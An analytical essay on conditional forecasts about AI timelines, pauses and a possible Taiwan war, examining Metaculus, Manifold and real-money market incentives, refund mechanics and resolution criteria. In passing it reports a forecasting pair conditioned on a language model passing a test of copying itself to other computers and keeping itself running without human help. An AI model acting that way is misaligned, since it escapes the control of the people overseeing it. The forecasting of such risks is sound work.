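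Manifold runs play-money markets. Users trade in mana, which they can't convert into cash, and each new user gets 1,000 mana for free. A Yes share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.4 mana corresponds to a probability of 40%. Anyone can create a market, and the creator usually decides how it resolves. Manifold has no special format for conditional questions, so the creator writes the condition into the question and promises to resolve the market as "N/A" if the condition fails, which cancels the market. Everyone then gets their stake back, but traders who had sold shares at a profit have to return it, and some can end up with a negative balance.

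Creators can't be sure of keeping this promise. In 2024 Manifold stopped them from resolving markets N/A in ordinary cases, because some traders were cashing out profits before a cancellation could take them back. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, who had already promised refunds to traders, worried that a good way of estimating conditional probabilities would disappear. Manifold now lets only its moderators and staff resolve markets N/A, and tells creators not to set up markets that rely on it. Traders in a conditional market therefore have to trust a moderator to cancel it when the time comes, which may be decades away.

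### The AI questions that exist

Few questions on either site connect AI to a policy or a war. The table shows four Metaculus pairs that involve AI and two about Taiwan that don't.

| Condition | Outcome | Forecasters | If the condition happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026 | Date of AGI | 15 | 16 May 2030 (annulled) | 15 April 2028 |
| A language model passes a test of autonomous replication before 2025 | A pause in training a language model because of a dangerous capability | 28 | 3% (annulled) | 1% (resolved No) |
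| The US bans TikTok or forces its sale | US-China AI treaty | 11 | 1% (resolved No) | 5% (annulled) |
| AI wins a coding competition in 2024 | Frontier open-source AI | 18 | 20% (annulled) | 20% (resolved Yes) |
| China disavows force in Taiwan reunification | Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 19 | 10% | 41% |
| China invades Taiwan | China controls half of Taiwan by 2050 | 10 | 70% | 11% |

The first pair on Metaculus comes closest to what the legislator wants. Its 15 forecasters expected AGI 25 months later if three AI labs held back their systems' capabilities. But that condition was not met, and it concerned voluntary restraint by companies, which is very different from a pause imposed by governments. Neither site seems to have a pair that links an AGI date to a government pause, a ban, a treaty or a war.

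Since the condition failed, the remaining question in the pair has been the same as Metaculus's ordinary question about the date of AGI. About 1,900 people have answered the ordinary question, and in 2026 their median was 8 November 2030, more than two and a half years later than the 15 forecasters' date. That gap between the groups is larger than the difference the labs' restraint made to the forecast. The 15 also put AGI about six weeks earlier than the date some 1,700 forecasters were giving at the time for "weakly general" AI, a less demanding milestone. The 15 may expect faster progress than most people, or they may have entered their forecasts long ago and not updated them.

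The next three pairs come from the Conditional Cup, for which Metaculus planned about 60 pairs, one a week for 14 months. One of the Metaculus pairs includes a pause in training, but as the outcome rather than the condition. The condition was that a language model would pass a test of whether it could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running without human help. The 28 forecasters thought this would make a pause three times as likely, though still improbable. Their answers are evidence that alarming AI progress makes pauses more likely, which is the connection that confounds forecasts conditional on a pause, but they aren't evidence of how a pause would affect AGI.

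The other two Cup pairs are less useful for policy. The 11 Metaculus forecasters who answered the TikTok pair thought a ban or forced sale would make an AI treaty between the United States and China less likely, presumably because it would signal worsening relations. The 18 who answered the coding competition pair gave frontier open-source AI a 20% chance with or without the competition win, so as a group they saw no connection between the two. Frontier open-source AI later arrived without the win.

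The Manifold market *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* stood at 18% in December 2025, after 15 traders had exchanged 627 mana. Its creator wanted to know whether the damage to chip supplies would outweigh the boost from military research. The market closes in 2070 and resolves N/A if there is no war. If war breaks out before Metaculus resolves its AGI question, the creator will use that question to measure the change in timelines, and otherwise will look for another measure. One commenter objected that nobody can observe what would have happened without the war.

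Manifold's *If China invades Taiwan in 2023-2030, what will FLOP/s per dollar* concerns the price of computing power ten years after an invasion. Five traders, with 135 mana between them, gave a 19% chance that a dollar would buy less computing on the best AI chips than it did before the invasion, and a 29% chance that it would buy more than eight times as much. The market includes no forecast for a world without an invasion, so readers can't tell from it whether the traders expected an invasion to slow the improvement in chips.

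Some questions assume an AI outcome rather than a policy or shock. Manifold's *If the progress of AI experiences a slowdown before 2030* covers the possible causes of a slowdown, assuming one happens. In 2024 its 32 traders gave strict regulation a 75% chance of being one of the causes and major supply chain disruptions 45%. Regulation could be a likely explanation for a slowdown even if most regulation would slow nothing, so the 75% doesn't help predict the effect of a law. Metaculus also has a series of questions about the world five years after AGI, each answered by 14 to 168 people. In 2024, 36 forecasters gave a 10% chance on one of them, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* A government planning for a Taiwan crisis needs a forecast of AI progress that assumes the crisis instead.

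Real-money markets have questions about pauses but apparently no conditional pairs on AI, so people can bet on whether a company will pause but not on what would follow if it did. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026), traders on 10 October 2026 gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training before November. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* shows that a contract on Kalshi, a rival of Polymarket, stood at 13% in June. That contract pays out if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses research or development for safety reasons before 2027.

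In *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander suggests that one reason for the low trading volume is that the large sites can get rich without the questions behind important disagreements, which tend to be conditional, far off or hard to resolve. In January 2026, sports made up 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

### What a promise not to invade would reveal

The 31-point gap between Metaculus's paired questions on China disavowing force is a weaker argument for persuading Beijing to make such a promise than it looks, because most leaders who made it would already have decided against using force. A NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine would similarly be evidence about the leaders who imposed it.

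This could account for the whole gap. Suppose that in 242 of 1,000 equally likely futures China has leaders who would never invade, and 80 of those leaderships promise not to use force. In the other 758 futures the leaders have an even chance of invading whatever they say, and 20 of those leaderships make the same promise. China then invades in 10 of the 100 futures with a promise (10%) and in 369 of the 900 without one (41%), matching the site's forecasts. Pressing a reluctant leadership into making the promise would leave the risk of invasion at 50%.

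The promise might also itself change the chance of an invasion. It could lower the chance, because breaking the promise would embarrass Beijing, or raise it by persuading Taiwan to spend less on defence. The 19 forecasters may have had any of this in mind. A pair of questions about an AI treaty would have the same problem, since the governments most willing to sign a limit on AI are probably those that least intend to exceed it.

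### Why a good bet isn't worth making

The shortage of participants is clearest when conditional questions are compared with unconditional ones. About 1,000 people have traded Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?*, exchanging roughly 560,000 mana, about 900 times the volume of the market on war and AI timelines. Participation is also low on subjects other than AI. The last pair in the table, which Metaculus files under geopolitics, has only ten forecasters.

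The refund explains much of this. Suppose a market offers shares in "AGI by 2035 if war breaks out over Taiwan", with war having to begin within four years. The shares cost 40 cents and pay a dollar. A trader who has studied the subject thinks the true probability is 50%, so each share is worth 50 cents if the war happens, a profit of 25%. But the trader gives war only a 5% chance, and in the other 95% of cases the market returns the 40 cents. In general:

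Expected profit = P(condition) × (value ÷ price − 1)

= 0.05 × (0.50 ÷ 0.40 − 1) = 0.0125, or 1.25%

A trader who stakes $400 expects to gain $5 and has to wait up to four years for it. If war breaks out, the wait lasts until the AGI question resolves, perhaps in 2035. The same $400 would earn $68 over four years in a savings account paying 4% a year, with no risk or research.

Knowing more about AI doesn't make the trade worthwhile. A trader who was certain that war would bring AGI by 2035 would expect to make 60 cents on each 40-cent share if war broke out, a profit of 150%. But war has only a 5% chance of happening, so the expected return is 7.5% over four years, compared with 17% from the savings account.

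So the price can be badly wrong while no one has a reason to correct it. The table is for a trader who believes the true probability is 50%, cares only about expected profit and could earn 4% a year elsewhere for four years. The market pays no interest on stakes.

| Chance that the condition happens | Expected profit on $400 at a price of 40 cents | Prices at which this trader would not bet |
|---|---|---|
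| 5% | $5 | 11 to 89 cents |
| 25% | $25 | 30 to 70 cents |
| 50% | $50 | 37 to 63 cents |
| 95% | $95 | 42 to 58 cents |

If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, this trader would not trade at any market probability from 11% to 89%. The last row covers the other question in the pair, which assumes no war. There the same pricing error is worth $95, more than the savings account would pay, so traders have a reason to correct it. In a market on an unlikely shock, traders therefore pay attention mainly to the question that assumes the shock doesn't happen, which resembles an ordinary forecast.

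The same arithmetic applies on Manifold, where users trade in play money called mana. In the comments on Manifold's *New financial system* (2026), one heavy trader reported raising their minimum expected gain for a trade from 1.8% to 4% when free loans became unavailable. The bet on war and AGI wouldn't have met even the lower minimum. Users can borrow more mana at 0.03% a day, or 11.6% a year with compounding, but the interest would use up an expected profit of 1.25% in about six weeks.

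Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, but they do spend time. Forecasting both branches of a pair whose condition has a 5% chance takes twice the work, and the more difficult war branch has only a one in 20 chance of being scored. A forecaster competing for a leaderboard place can spend that extra time on a question that will certainly count.

### How a few people set the number

On Manifold an automated market maker will always trade, so a trader doesn't need to find somebody who wants the opposite bet. One common design holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. Suppose the pool has 100 of each, which puts the probability of Yes at 50%. A trader pays 100 mana, which the market maker turns into 100 new Yes shares and 100 new No shares, bringing the pool to 200 of each. It then gives the trader 150 Yes shares, leaving 50 Yes and 200 No, which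 returns the product to 10,000. The probability of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total, so it is now 200 ÷ 250, or 80%.

One bet of 100 mana, a tenth of the 1,000 every new user gets for free, has moved the forecast from 50% to 80%. In a pool with 10,000 shares of each kind, the same bet would move it only to 50.5%. Other traders ought to correct a mistake in the smaller pool, but they have little reason to when the condition is unlikely. A new user's free mana is more than people had traded in the war and chip markets combined.

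Prices in neglected markets can also stay inconsistent for a long time. Beside its chip market, Manifold listed one that gave China a 53% chance of matching the United States in AI chips by 2030 and another that gave a 26% chance if there was "no Doom" by then. By the law of total probability, both prices can be right only if the chance of doom by 2030 is at least 36%, and a chance that low would require China to reach parity in every case of doom. More likely, different people traded the two markets, or understood "parity" differently, and nobody found it worthwhile to trade the prices into line.

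Metaculus combines forecasts using a median that gives more weight to recent ones. This limits the effect of a single extreme answer but doesn't make up for having too few forecasters. If seven of 15 forecasters answer 10% or less and another seven answer 40% or more, the last forecaster can move an ordinary median anywhere from 10% to 40%, so it would be unwise to read much into the 2-point gap between the paired questions on training pauses.

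Having few active traders isn't always a problem. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) reports that 1% of wallets controlled 68% of trading volume in markets on the 2026 congressional elections, but those markets still offer a large reward to anyone who notices that the big traders are wrong. When a market is conditional on an event with a 5% chance of happening, traders have little to gain from correcting a mispriced share, so the error is likely to persist.

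### Subsidies, loans and interest

A sponsor can pay people to trade by adding money to the market maker's pool. Traders who move the price towards the right answer then profit at the sponsor's expense. According to Manifold's *Guidance for running a market*, the site adds a subsidy of 20 mana to every market, on top of what the creator pays, and gives creators 5 mana for each of the first 50 traders they attract. Anyone can add to the subsidy. The bonus for attracting traders rewards popular questions over those that assume an unlikely event.

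Subsidies are cheap for conditional markets because the sponsor also gets a refund if the condition fails. If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, a sponsor can fund a pool 20 times as large for the same expected loss. But a larger pool doesn't shorten the wait. The trader in the earlier example would need an expected profit of more than $68 to give up the savings account, and at a price of 40 cents, even a trader certain of the outcome could expect only $30. The subsidy helps only if the price starts far enough from the truth or if traders don't mind tying up their money. A Manifold market on an international moratorium on frontier AI development by the end of 2033 had about 10,000 mana in its pool, but only nine people had traded it, putting the chance at 23%. This was an ordinary market without a refund, and a conditional one would probably have attracted no more traders.

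Manifold uses loans to make waiting for a market to resolve less of a burden. Each day it lends users at least 1% of the value of their open positions, interest-free, and they repay the loan when the market resolves. The blog post *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* calculates how much this helps someone who stakes 100 mana on a fair coin toss that pays out in a week. It assumes a very impatient trader, who values mana tomorrow at 99% of mana today. Without loans, the bet is worth −6.8 mana. A daily loan of 1% of the remaining stake improves that only to −6.6, because the loans arrive slowly and the trader has to repay them. Paying the trader 1% interest a day instead would bring it to −0.07, and a slightly higher rate would make the bet exactly fair.

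The example understates the value of loans for very long markets. At 1% of the remaining stake each day, a trader would get back 97% of the stake within a year and could use it elsewhere. Manifold's limits reduce this benefit. Users without a subscription can't borrow more than their net worth in total, so a loan against a market that closes in 2070 may take the place of a loan against one that closes next month. Loans are also available only for markets with more than ten traders. This excludes the chip market, which has five, and the moratorium market, so traders can't get loans on the sites' most neglected questions, where loans might have helped.

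In January 2026, Manifold also began paying 5% annual interest on open positions, but withdrew it almost at once. Among other reasons, it said that users had created fake markets to collect interest and that the return of daily loans made interest less necessary. Some traders disagreed, arguing that a cap on total loans without interest would push people towards short-term markets.

Kalshi and Polymarket do pay interest, according to *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*. If the refund came with four years' interest, the bet on war and AGI would be slightly better than leaving the money in a savings account, but still a poor reward for research. To expect a profit of $1,000, the trader would have to stake $80,000, and in a thin market, buying that much would push the price past 50 cents long before the trader finished.

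Real-money sites may eventually let traders put down less money. Kalshi's chief executive, quoted in a16z's *Prediction markets they grow up so fast*, complains that a $100 hedge requires a $100 deposit, which is too expensive for large financial firms. (a16z, a venture capital firm, is an investor in Kalshi.) Kalshi is working with its regulator on margin trading, in which the deposit covers only part of the possible loss. This seems well suited to bets conditional on a war, since nobody loses anything 95% of the time. But if war broke out, everyone who had bet wrongly on its consequences would owe money in the same week, probably during a financial crisis, and the exchange would have to cover those who couldn't pay.

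### Markets in combinations of events

Another approach is to sell shares in combinations of events. Kalshi already offers "combo" contracts, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi vs. Polymarket*, though sports account for about 90% of its volume. If a share in "war" costs 5 cents and a share in "war and AGI by 2035" costs 2 cents, the implied probability of AGI given war is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. These prices give a conditional forecast even if nobody has set up a conditional market. But if the combination cost 3 cents, the implied probability would be 60%, so a site that quotes whole cents can't show anything between 40% and 60%.

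Combinations don't reduce the stake either for a trader who wants to bet only on AI. The 2-cent share on its own is also a bet on war. To cancel out that part, the trader buys four-tenths of a "no war" share at 95 cents, which costs 38 cents. The package then costs 40 cents and pays the same as the conditional bet: a 40-cent refund if there is no war, a dollar if there is a war and AGI arrives by 2035, and nothing if there is a war and AGI doesn't arrive by then.

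A combinatorial market prices all combinations of a set of events together and treats a trader's bets as a single portfolio, so the trader only has to deposit enough to cover the worst possible result. Someone who stakes $400 on AGI if there is a war and $400 on AGI if there isn't can lose at most $400, because one of the bets will be cancelled. If 20 conditions each had a 5% chance and exactly one of them had to happen, the same $400 could back a $400 bet on every one. With a 25% edge in each bet, the expected profit would be $100, compared with $5 from betting on only one condition.

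Such a market also uses trades on one question to update the forecasts on related ones. In the opening example, a higher chance of war lowered the headline forecast for AGI. A combinatorial market would make that adjustment automatically, without anyone having to trade on AGI.

The drawback of a combinatorial market is the number of combinations, which passes a billion with only 30 yes-or-no events. The operator has to simplify, usually by assuming that most events affect one another only through a few others, and a wrong assumption will distort the prices. A combinatorial market also wouldn't create knowledge that its traders lack. It would help if many people have views about how a war or a pause would affect AI but are put off by the cost of betting. If few people have thought about the question, the prices will still depend on those few.

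### Paying for people's time

An organiser can avoid the problem of unlikely conditions by paying forecasters for their hours instead of their accuracy. A panel member who receives the same fee whether or not a pause happens has no financial reason to neglect the pause branch. Panels can also give questions more attention than any public pair receives. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* spent between 25 and 100 hours each. However, panel members on a fixed fee lose no money for careless answers, and the budget limits the size of the panel.

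Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, ran a two-day workshop on AI policy in 2023, soon after the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on leading AI development. According to Metaculus, the organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and experts listed developments that would push the world towards each one. The group ranked these developments, matched the most important 20 or so to possible government policies and agreements between AI labs, and turned them into forecasting questions.

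About 20 people took part, but each question received only five or six forecasts on average, fewer than any Metaculus pair in the table. In one comparison involving hardware policies, the median forecast was a 51% chance in one case, and 68% in the other, that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. With so few forecasters, one or two people could have produced that 17-point gap. Metaculus warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", and they are now mainly of historical interest.

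One group at the workshop also wrote a story about how a lasting pause might happen. Terrorists use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the public outcry leads to a treaty against the largest training runs. China, at least five years behind, joins to keep its access to chips. A forecast made with that story in mind would be about a pause with strong public support and a weak competitor. Someone who pictured a grudging truce between two equal rivals would be answering a different question, and in a group of six, the median could easily depend on how many people pictured each scenario.

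AI forecasters could do this work more cheaply than people. Alexander expects that bots will soon be able to consider a question for pennies, and proposes play-money markets where bots do the trading. At that price, it would hardly matter that a site annuls 19 of every 20 forecasts. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions. But Metaculus left conditional questions out of its spring contest for bots, even though bots built from its free template can already answer them. If most bots run on the same few language models, a hundred bots will also produce fewer independent forecasts than a hundred people would.

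## Deciding whether a pause, a war or AGI has happened

Someone has to make two rulings to resolve a conditional forecast, one on whether the condition was met and one on the outcome. A mistake in either can change the gap between the two forecasts in a pair.

Suppose governments decide whether to pause AI for reasons unrelated to its progress, so confounding isn't a problem. Of 1,000 equally likely futures, 100 contain a real halt to training, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 30 of them. Another 100 contain only weak measures that slow nothing, and AGI arrives by 2035 in 50 of those. In the other 800, governments do nothing and AGI arrives by 2035 in 400. A real halt therefore lowers the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50% to 30%.

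If the weak measures also count as pauses, the forecasts become 40% with a pause (80 of 200) and 50% without, which halves the estimated effect. Criteria so strict that they miss half of the real halts distort the forecasts less, giving 30% with a pause and 49% without. Their main drawback is that they lower the chance of the condition being met from 10% to 5%, so the site is even more likely to annul the forecast that assumes a pause.

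Mistakes about the outcome also tend to shrink the gap between the two forecasts. If the people ruling on AGI miss a real case with probability m and declare a false one with probability f, and forecasters allow for this, the gap is multiplied by 1 − m − f. If both probabilities are 10%, forecasts of 30% with a pause and 50% without one become 34% and 50%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 16. But a pause can also make real cases more likely to be missed, since a company that built AGI in defiance of a ban would have good reason to hide it. If a third of the AGI systems built during pauses stayed secret and there were no other mistakes, the forecast with a pause would fall from 30% to 20%, and the pause would seem to lower the chance of AGI by 30 points instead of 20.

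### What would count as a pause

Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, the market that nine traders put at 23%, has four requirements. Governments must explicitly aim to halt the training of frontier systems beyond some threshold, or set limits on capability or compute (the amount of computation used in training) that are strict enough to prevent AGI. The measure must cover general-purpose systems. The United States, China, the EU and the UK must all adopt it, or a smaller coalition must adopt it and commit to enforcing it on everyone else through sanctions or export controls and credible threats to go further. The measure must also have real enforcement, such as chip controls, inspections or penalties. If the intention to enforce it is unclear, the market resolves No by default.

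These criteria exclude many measures that a newspaper might call a pause:

- a voluntary halt by AI companies
- a declaration by heads of state with no means of enforcement
- a ban on autonomous weapons or some other narrow use
- an American law against large training runs, with no plan to enforce it abroad
- a treaty between the United States and China that leaves out the EU and the UK and threatens nobody
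- a system of audits like the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), at least until the safety institutes overseeing it used their power to pause development

The "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that Axios described in July 2026 could fail to meet Manifold's criteria if European countries didn't sign it. On Metaculus, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. Such a treaty could resolve the Metaculus question Yes and leave Manifold's at No, while an American-led coalition without China could do the reverse.

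Manifold's criteria are otherwise loose. They set no minimum duration, so a one-month halt could count. They also set no upper limit on the threshold, so traders could argue over whether a cap that no company would reach for years counts. The introduction mentions bans on deploying AI, but the detailed criteria cover only training and limits on compute or capability. A forecast of AGI conditional on this market resolving Yes would average over measures with very different effects.

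### The directive of June 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the institute asked when the United States, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50% chance of such a restriction by 2030.

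Two days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

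The order didn't count as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released the models on 9 June. The same order sent a week earlier might well have counted, though it would have had almost the same effect on AI research. Some of the panel's forecasters had argued that governments usually regulate the use of AI after release, and the June order fits that pattern.

The question also required safety grounds, while the order cited national security. Anthropic understood the worry to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, but the letter gave no details. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026) lists the measure under international trade, as an export ban. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not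 made the order public. Fortune (2026) traced the order to the Commerce Department, but nobody could have resolved a question that required the official text.

A second borderline case followed within two weeks. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and delayed a wider release at the government's request, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports. This time the government acted before release, but OpenAI complied voluntarily. FRI said it would watch the case to see whether the government's actions met its criteria.

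A question writer responded to the Anthropic order with Manifold's *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*. The question covers released and unreleased models, accepts any security or safety rationale, and excludes voluntary compliance with a request. Its criteria run to more than a dozen clauses and are confusing about restrictions lifted within 72 hours, which are listed among the events that do *not* qualify but "still count" according to the same item.

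None of these measures halted training. If a pair of conditional questions had asked about AGI "if a major government restricts an AI model", an 18-day dispute over a jailbreak could have permanently resolved the condition as met, and readers would have learned very little about a pause from the remaining forecast.

### Invasion, blockade and quarantine

Manifold's main market on an invasion of Taiwan follows a Metaculus question that requires China to deploy at least 1,000 military personnel to Taiwan in order to bring the main island under its rule. Traders have asked whether a successful blockade would count, or the capture of Kinmen, a Taiwanese island near the Chinese coast. The market's creator referred the query about a blockade to Metaculus. Under the quoted wording, neither would count without troops on Taiwan itself, but one trader complained that the uncertainty made it hard to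 work out a fair price.

For AI, a blockade could matter almost as much as an invasion, because it could also stop the island's chips from reaching American data centres. Suppose that of 1,000 futures, 100 contain an invasion, 200 a blockade without an invasion, and 700 neither. AGI arrives by 2035 in 30%, 35% and 50% of them respectively. The forecast given no invasion is then 47%, because it includes the blockades. Someone who took "no invasion" to mean peace would put the effect of an invasion at 17 percentage points instead of 20, and would miss the effect of a blockade. The strict definition of a pause caused a smaller error in the earlier example because the halts it missed were rare.

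A blockade is harder to define than a landing. Manifold's *China blockades Taiwan in 2025?* required that Chinese forces physically keep ships out of a main port and that one of several named news agencies, newspapers, defence ministries or alliances confirm a "blockade". A military exercise could count if it met both tests. These tests could cover anything from a brief closure to a long siege. The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran five war games without fixing the level of escalation in advance. Some teams went on to heavy violence and others found a way to limit it, according to the Center's *Report Launch*.

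Forecasts exist for different levels of conflict, but they may not be consistent with each other. In Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023), 90 forecasters gave a 40% chance by 2030. Eleven forecasters gave a 29% chance of a milder step, a customs quarantine, in Metaculus user will_aldred's question *Will China impose a customs quarantine on Taiwan before the following years?* The figures don't contradict each other, because China could blockade Taiwan without imposing a quarantine first, but with so few forecasters the difference may mean little. The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that market probabilities were higher for more limited conflicts than for invasion.

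Even a clear military event can be disputed. In January 2026, US special forces seized Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade Venezuela that year. Quartz (2026) reports that Polymarket ruled the raid was not an invasion because the contract required an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". Some traders accused the site of redefining the word. The Taiwan question also depends on China's purpose, so a raid to capture Taiwan's president could cause the same argument. The 1,000-troop requirement would settle that argument only if the raid was small.

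### Two definitions of AGI

The Metaculus question that many people quote as a forecast for AGI requires one system to do four things. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question, lists them:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask the machine
- assemble a detailed model car, when given suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%
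- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

A public demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote of a committee can settle the question. The committee is the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks.

LEAP's definition leaves out robots and is far more demanding about office work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance before 2100 and, assuming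 it happens by then, a median date of 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 40% by 2050.

Software that can't do physical tasks could meet LEAP's criteria but fail Metaculus's, which require a system to assemble a model car. A system that does well on tests could also meet Metaculus's criteria without being able to replace an accountant. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders gave a 76% chance that the Metaculus question will resolve on a system that the market's creator wouldn't call AGI.

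In a conditional pair, the same shock can also affect the AGI date differently under each definition. A war that doubled the price of chips could push a system past LEAP's cost limit without making it any less capable. A ban on selling advanced AI would stop it from being commercially available. Metaculus has no cost limit, but it dates AGI from the first public description, so a secret system wouldn't count until somebody revealed it. Metaculus also requires all four abilities, so the last to arrive sets the date. If that is assembling the car, a pause that held back only language models might not change the forecast.

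### Letting a panel decide

A panel vote can settle a question that no single test could, such as whether AI beats most professionals in every office job, and it gives researchers a clear result to score forecasts against. But forecasters then have to predict how the panel will vote as well as how the technology will develop, and an early LEAP question showed how easily people confuse the two.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario for AI progress. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid" as the best match at the end of 2030. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the discrepancy, and the blogger titotal explained what it meant in *Explaining a subtle but important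 error in the LEAP survey*. The paper's main text described the chance of rapid progress and a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", but neither matched what the experts had estimated.

The probability of an event, the probability that a panel will say it happened, and the share of panelists expected to say so can differ widely. In titotal's example, an expert believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with probability 90% if progress really is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 36%. If 90% and 20% are instead the shares of panelists who would choose it, the expert expects either a large majority or a small minority but has to give a single number. The expert's best answer is 36%, the average, if the score is based on squared errors, but 20%, the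 more likely share, if it is based on absolute errors. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

FRI corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". FRI defended the format, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question couldn't be scored, and that a stubborn expert can still usefully predict what colleagues will think. It also pointed out that the report's main findings didn't depend on this one question. titotal accepted much of this but replied that a 50% answer could come from someone who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. The suggested remedy is to ask experts directly for the chance of rapid progress, and then ask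 separately how the panel will vote.

The later AGI question is clearer because it asks whether more than half of the panel agrees, but forecasts on it still mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. In titotal's example, the chance of a panel majority is 90% if AGI has arrived and 20% if it hasn't. With those figures, a pause that lowered the chance of AGI from 50% to 30% would lower the chance of a panel majority from 55% to 41%, a drop of 14 points instead of 20.

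### Outcomes that are themselves forecasts, or decades away

Manifold's market on whether a war over Taiwan would shorten AI timelines resolves based on a change in the Metaculus forecast for AGI. It could therefore resolve within weeks of a war, without waiting for AGI. But the criteria don't specify which two dates to compare or how large the change must be, and the creator is open to revising them.

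Choosing which dates to compare is difficult because forecasts move before a war starts. Suppose forecasters expect AGI in 2031 without a war and in 2034 with one, and their overall forecast is the average weighted by the chance of war. If that chance rises from 10% to 70% during a long crisis, the forecast will move back 1.8 years before the invasion and only another 0.9 years when it happens. Starting the comparison before the crisis would capture more of the war's effect, but also more unrelated AI news. Either way, the market would measure forecasters' beliefs about the effect, which could be wrong.

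Questions can become harder to resolve the longer they stay open. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to resolve in 2199, long after its author could sit on the committee. Its programming and exam questions date from around 2021, and AI developers may by now have trained on the answers. LEAP's AGI question runs to 2100, but LEAP plans surveys only through 2028, so somebody would have to keep the panel going or appoint a new one. Links between sites also break. A trader in Manifold's invasion market noticed that the Metaculus page it depended on had vanished and found the question at another address, and the market's creator then updated the link.

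### Strict criteria, broad criteria and a worked example

The table applies three sets of criteria to five possible measures, assuming that any company involved is OpenAI or xAI.

| Measure | Manifold's moratorium market | LEAP's release question | Manifold's access market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order suspending foreign access to a released model | No | No | Yes |
| Order blocking a new model's release on safety grounds | No | Yes | Yes |
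| Limited release at a government's request | No | Unclear | No |
| US-China compute cap with inspections | Only with threats against outsiders | Probably not | Probably not |
| The same cap, joined by the EU and the UK | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

The compute caps would probably slow AI the most, but two of the three questions might still resolve No. If the criteria counted every row as "government restricts AI", the question would resolve Yes sooner and more often, but the forecast would mostly be about short-lived orders on access. Strict criteria isolate one policy, but the condition may never be met, and the "no" branch would include many policies that almost meet it.

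A question writer can reduce the problem of near misses by annulling them. A pair on a compute cap might read as follows:

> The condition holds if, on 31 December 2028, national laws in both the United States and China limit the compute that anyone, including the government, may use to train an AI model, counting compute spent on any earlier model from which it was built. Both limits must carry penalties, have taken effect between 1 January and 30 June 2028, and have applied without a break since. Neither may be higher than the largest training run completed before 2027, a figure stated in the question. The condition fails if neither country had a national limit or licence requirement for training runs at any time in 2027 or 2028. In every other case, the organiser annuls both forecasts. Published laws settle the condition, or statements from both governments if a law is secret. The outcome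 occurs if, by 31 December 2035, an AI system exists that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, even if the system is secret, unavailable to buy or expensive to run. In January 2037, a majority of 15 experts, whom the question names along with substitutes, decides whether the outcome occurred. If they find that such a system existed before 2029, the organiser annuls both forecasts.

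A cap no higher than the largest run of 2026 would immediately stop companies from scaling up, and counting earlier models prevents them from splitting one big run into several small ones. The question requires penalties but not proof that everyone obeys, because forecasters should account for cheating when judging what a cap would do. The six-month minimum excludes measures as brief as the June 2026 order.

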